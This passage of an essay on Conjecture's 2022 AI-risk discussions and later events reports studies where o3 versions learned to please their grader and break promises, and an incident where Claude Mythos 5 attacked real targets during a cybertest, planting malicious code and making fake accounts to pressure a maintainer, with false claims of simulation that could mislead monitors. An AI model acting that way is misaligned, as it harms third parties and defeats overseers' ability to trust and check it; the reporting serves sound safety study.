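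### Readers take up the last point

In the comments, one reader asked Shah to say more and suggested a mechanism. If a model already has a clear concept of helpfulness, punishing unhelpful behaviour in training might direct the model's planning towards that concept. The reader worried that the model's concept might not match what people want, either because people understand their own wishes poorly or because the training data reflect them poorly.

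Shah accepted the mechanism as a decent summary of his view, and the mismatch as a plausible way for it to fail. But he wrote that people don't have to solve all of moral philosophy if an AI leaves them in control and respects their preferences where those are clear. He was more concerned about bad training data, which might produce either an AI that sometimes tells people what they want to hear but is otherwise nice, or one that tampers with every source of information so that things merely look good. He thought the first would be "mostly fine", but didn't know which to expect. The reader replied that people may also misunderstand what being in control involves, and that long, open-ended projects reward an AI for gathering resources whatever its goal.

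The exchange supports Miotti's claim about commenters better than the correction about brains does. Within a few paragraphs, Shah's one-sentence account had grown to include a mechanism and two ways it could fail, and Shah had said which one worried him. The exchange made no progress on how likely those failures were.

Another commenter agreed with Leahy that alignment gets harder as models grow more capable, but was more hopeful, partly because he expected near misses to make the leading laboratories more careful before any AI could deceive them. The swarm incident that helped change Amodei's mind in 2026 fits the first half of that forecast well.

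### Models that aim to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence on Shah's idea that wanting to do good is the easiest thing for training to produce. It studies an alternative, in which a model learns to work out what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers, so training can't favour one over the other.

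To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They did not just put these claims in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job.

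A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more informative than the rates because both sets of documents contain a lot about honesty and seem to have made the models more honest overall. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more, though the strength of the trend varied.

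The late version was clearly able to keep a promise, so this is a failure by Shah's own measure. It also supports Leahy's doubt that outputs reveal motivations, since the problem appeared only when the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding training examples may not help, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on those too. But the tendency grew over the course of training and researchers could measure it in the laboratory, which is closer to the gradual, visible problem Shah expected than to a sudden jump. These versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how often the models OpenAI releases behave this way.

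### A model that knew better

A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

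In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The researchers saw similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

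Here too the model had the knowledge to behave well, so Shah's measure of progress is whether developers can fix the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or only better at recognising tests, and Leahy's worry about unchecked cases concerns this difference.

The case also makes "keeping up" look harder than Shah's definition suggests. People could examine the attack afterwards and see that it was wrong, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor, since a monitor that reads the reasoning may accept the excuse. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons as though the situation is a simulation.

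### Low risk, for now

Leahy had asked how anyone would check whether a system was aligned enough to trust with improving itself. Anthropic attempted a more modest check in August 2026, arguing that its current models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

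The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The review's main point favours Leahy, because limited capability is the one protection that a sharp left turn would remove. Shah's story depends on supervision and training working before such a turn, and the reviewers did not think that either was yet the main reason for the low risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

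## Permission to publish, the pause and what followed

People at the AI laboratories had warned that their leadership and communications teams would scrutinize anything they said in public, so Conjecture offered every participant safeguards, which Miotti lists in the *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*. Participants could clarify what they had written, redact anything they considered an infohazard or a public-relations risk, or veto publication altogether. Conjecture would also moderate the comments strictly.

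The veto let a researcher agree to a session without first agreeing to publish it, but Conjecture could organise and run a discussion and then have nothing to publish. The veto also gave employers a second chance to object, since an employee will rarely publish against the company's advice.

### What became of each discussion

| Guest | Affiliation | Status in February 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
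| Paul Christiano | ARC | To appear shortly | Published 24 February 2023 |
| John Wentworth | Independent | To appear shortly | Not in the series; no public explanation |
| Rohin Shah | DeepMind | Pending approval | Published 1 May 2023 |
| Unnamed researcher | OpenAI | OpenAI had advised against publishing | Unpublished |

After the OpenAI researcher had taken part in the discussion, the company "strongly recommended" not publishing it. Miotti doesn't report what OpenAI objected to, or whether it objected to anything in particular. Although this was a recommendation and not a ban, Conjecture treated the matter as closed.

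The absence of Wentworth's discussion is harder to explain. Miotti's index page for the series contains only the retrospective and the other two transcripts, and Conjecture also counts two published discussions in a later announcement. Neither Miotti nor Conjecture seems to have explained what happened to the third. Wentworth was independent, so an employer's refusal is an unlikely reason. He may have used his veto, or nobody may have finished the editing, but both are guesses. Of the two missing transcripts, only OpenAI's is evidence that employers kept the debate private.

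### Who refused

Miotti writes in the retrospective that most people Conjecture contacted were very interested, but that many later said their organisations would not approve of them sharing their positions publicly. Quinn, one of the first readers to comment, wished for a way to downvote those organisations, and suspected that the refusals came more from nervous human-resources or legal departments than from any real danger of leaking research.

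Of the seven organisations invited, only ARC, DeepMind and OpenAI had supplied a participant. Another reader noticed that the wording seemed to imply that the other four, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and MIRI, had all stopped interested staff from taking part. The reader found this surprising and asked for details.

Miotti withdrew much of the claim in the answer, writing that people at Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and MIRI had not been interested at the time. People at Anthropic had said that their company was very strict about public communications and very wary of public-relations risks, and in the end they did not participate. The comment ends, "In the post I over generalized to not go into full details." It appears in *All of Andrea_Miotti's Comments + Replies* and on Miotti's LessWrong profile.

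After this correction, the evidence of employers obstructing the discussions concerns two organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI case is stronger because it involves a finished discussion. The Anthropic case is second-hand, and it isn't clear whether staff there asked for permission or knew the rules and didn't try. "Many" could still be accurate if Conjecture approached several people at each laboratory, but Miotti gives no numbers. FTX's bankruptcy would be enough to explain a lack of interest in a debate among the Future Fund's staff that winter.

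The weaker claim still matters, because Conjecture most wanted to hear from the three AGI laboratories, and two of them appear to have been obstacles. But a reader who took the original wording literally would have applied some of Quinn's downvotes to organisations whose staff had not been interested. Miotti does not appear to have changed the post, so anyone who skips the comments still sees the original wording.

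Miotti's post, which criticised organisations for discouraging their employees from speaking, listed Shah's discussion as "pending approval before publication". Shah wrote that he had not yet sent the transcript to anyone at DeepMind, because Conjecture still had to clean it up. He had told Miotti this. He expected some scrutiny from DeepMind's leadership and communications teams, but not "heavy" scrutiny. He thought it mostly inaccurate to say that DeepMind had discouraged him from discussing AI risk, and pointed to his many comments on the forum as evidence.

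Shah added that nothing in the post contradicted this, and that he was only worried readers might get the wrong idea. One reader replied that the post gave the impression that DeepMind had approved the conversation and was reviewing the text. That overstated how far the process had got, since DeepMind had nothing to review. The transcript came out nine and a half weeks later, which suggests that DeepMind did not delay it for long.

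### Why Conjecture paused

Miotti had "mixed feelings" about pausing. The discussions had taken a lot of time to organise and run, and the resistance to holding and publishing them was disappointing. But participants and moderators had found them enjoyable and valuable, and Miotti expected even a few published transcripts to improve public debate. Conjecture would consider running more if interest revived.

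Miotti also thought that Conjecture's status in the field had been too low to get enough traction, and encouraged "any high-status person" to try something similar. This doesn't fit very well with the complaint about employers. A more prestigious host would help a good deal if people just weren't interested, but if company rules were the main obstacle, it would help only if companies bent their rules for it. Miotti's correction moved three organisations from the group held back by company rules to the group that wasn't interested, which makes the status explanation more plausible than it looked in the post.

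In June 2023, a group of anonymous authors published a long critique of Conjecture. They judged most of its public research to be low quality, and thought that all of it combined would fall short of a workshop paper. They partly blamed inexperience, and contrasted Conjecture's leaders with Christiano, who had a clear record of useful ideas before he founded ARC. They also accused Conjecture of exaggerating its stature in AI safety to government, and questioned Leahy's trustworthiness. Some of these accusations came from confidential sources, so outsiders can't check them. One commenter who shared the low opinion of Conjecture's research found the criticism of Leahy's character unconvincing.

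The authors recommended working at most other safety organisations rather than at Conjecture, and asked people to consider how far they wanted to legitimise it. But they welcomed public debates involving its staff, citing Christiano's discussion with Alfour as an example.

Conjecture's leadership called the critique a "hit piece". They agreed that the company's research output had been weak and noted that they had already written this. They thought the attacks on the company's reputation came partly from disagreements over strategy. Conjecture had criticised people in the effective altruism movement for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and opposed the release of GPT-4. The critics answered that such views were common among people they knew and had played no part in their judgement. As evidence of its openness, Conjecture cited its debate project and said it had sometimes turned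 down private debates with people who did not want to be on the record.

The critique only partly supports Miotti's explanation, because it shows that some people in the field had a low opinion of Conjecture by mid-2023, but not that anyone declined an invitation in 2022 for that reason. Conjecture's relations with funders may have mattered as well. The company said in its reply that it had been discussing its plans in August 2022 with the Future Fund team and about 15 people who distributed grants. Grant-makers who are deciding whether to support a company have a reason to avoid arguing with it in public, whatever they think of it.

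### The standing offer

By the time of the critique, Conjecture had replaced its invitations with an open offer to debate AI risk in public. Anyone could email Conjecture with some information about themselves, a topic and a platform. By default, the discussion would be streamed live on YouTube or Twitch. Conjecture would not accept everyone and would generally give priority to people with more reach or prominence.

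Conjecture said its earlier project had been quite technical and had involved people already deep in the field, whereas AI risk was now becoming a mainstream subject. It therefore suggested broad topics, such as whether powerful AI would lead to human extinction by default, whether open-source development was a good idea, and whether a global moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was feasible. As an example, it linked to a debate between Leahy and Joseph Jacks, an investor in open-source software, on whether AGI is an existential risk.

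Live video avoided the problem of unpublished transcripts, because the audience saw the debate as it happened. It also removed every protection that Conjecture had offered to laboratory staff. A company that checks its researchers' public statements can't check a live stream beforehand, so the new format was probably least suitable for the people Conjecture had originally most wanted to hear from.

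Conjecture argued that public debates spread truth by testing ideas and filtering out weaker arguments. The only commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum announcement called this "extremely not true". The commenter said public debates very rarely converge on the truth, because speakers are under pressure to look good and many things that sound good in a debate don't hold up under careful analysis. The commenter suggested private discussions between experts with a public summary afterwards, joint write-ups by people who disagree, public talks with questions, or panels.

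The first of these is close to what Conjecture had just stopped doing. The 2022 sessions had no audience, and people could take several minutes over an answer. Shah could spend much of his time getting Leahy to define a term, which would be dull to watch on video. Christiano could sit through a long series of questions about how his supervision scheme worked. Neither pair reached the truth in two hours either, but both learned more precisely where they disagreed. The commenter's objection is therefore a stronger argument against the standing offer than against the project it replaced.

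### Conjecture and Miotti by 2026

The written discussions do not seem to have resumed. Shah's transcript was the last entry in the series, and there is no sign that Conjecture started another. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was winding down. He had previously advised ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and became its US director.

Miotti is ControlAI's founder and executive director. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, compares the extinction risk from AI to that from nuclear war and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion piece for *Time*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act at once and not wait for "another warning shot". A month earlier, in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti (2026)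 pointed to a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models had become too dangerous. OpenAI had recently announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework.

In 2023 Miotti wanted the laboratories to learn one another's positions as a first step towards acting together. A legal prohibition would instead bind them whether or not they understood or trusted each other, but governments would then have to agree among themselves.

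Miotti has continued to argue in comment threads. In one, Miotti defended a proposed rule against AI systems improving other AI systems. The rule would apply only to "found systems", which mathematical optimisation produces, and not to code that people write. Miotti thought this would leave most harmless software unaffected. Cody Rushing replied that the rule would still cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, because training finds their weights by optimisation.

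In another thread, Miotti quoted an October 2023 podcast in which Amodei said that pausing AI development "doesn't make much sense to me". Miotti had expected public statements to work this way, as commitments that others can bring up later. Amodei has been fairly consistent since then. He called for a slowdown in 2026 but still rejected a general pause that November.

### Whether laboratory staff speak more freely

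In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Nothing connects these agreements to the unpublished discussion of 2022, but an OpenAI researcher at that time had more to lose by displeasing the company than outsiders knew.

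California has since given some employees legal protection. Under SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not punish staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The protection applies to reports made to the authorities or to people inside the company with power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law would have done little for Conjecture's guests, because it doesn't protect researchers who give the public their opinions, such as by telling LessWrong readers that alignment looks harder than their company admits.

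Employees have nevertheless become much more outspoken. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their numbers made it hard for any company to single someone out. The request was also close to what Amodei called for in September, so at Anthropic, at least, signatories were at odds with their chief executive only briefly, if at all.

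Criticism of particular companies has come more often from people leaving them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026 reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, according to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he led the writing of its safety reports, and had called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Little can be inferred from these cases about how freely the two could have spoken if they had wanted to stay.

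The clearest change is at Anthropic, whose staff had cited strict communications rules in 2022. The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Miotti wanted definite public statements like this one. Hubinger is a senior employee who stayed at the company, though his view of current models matches the company's.

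Signing a letter or giving an estimate is still easier than defending a view under questioning. A signatory endorses someone else's text, and nobody asks what would change their mind. In the 2022 discussions, readers learned the most from the follow-up questions. Leahy's and Shah's estimates of doom alone would not have shown how much they agreed on. Hubinger's estimate shows how worried Hubinger is, but readers would need a similar conversation to find out what the estimate depends on.

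METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is the nearest thing in 2026 to the questioning Conjecture wanted. Anthropic had a veto over the review, much like the one Conjecture gave its guests. But METR was examining a company's report, and readers learn little from the review about what individual employees believe.
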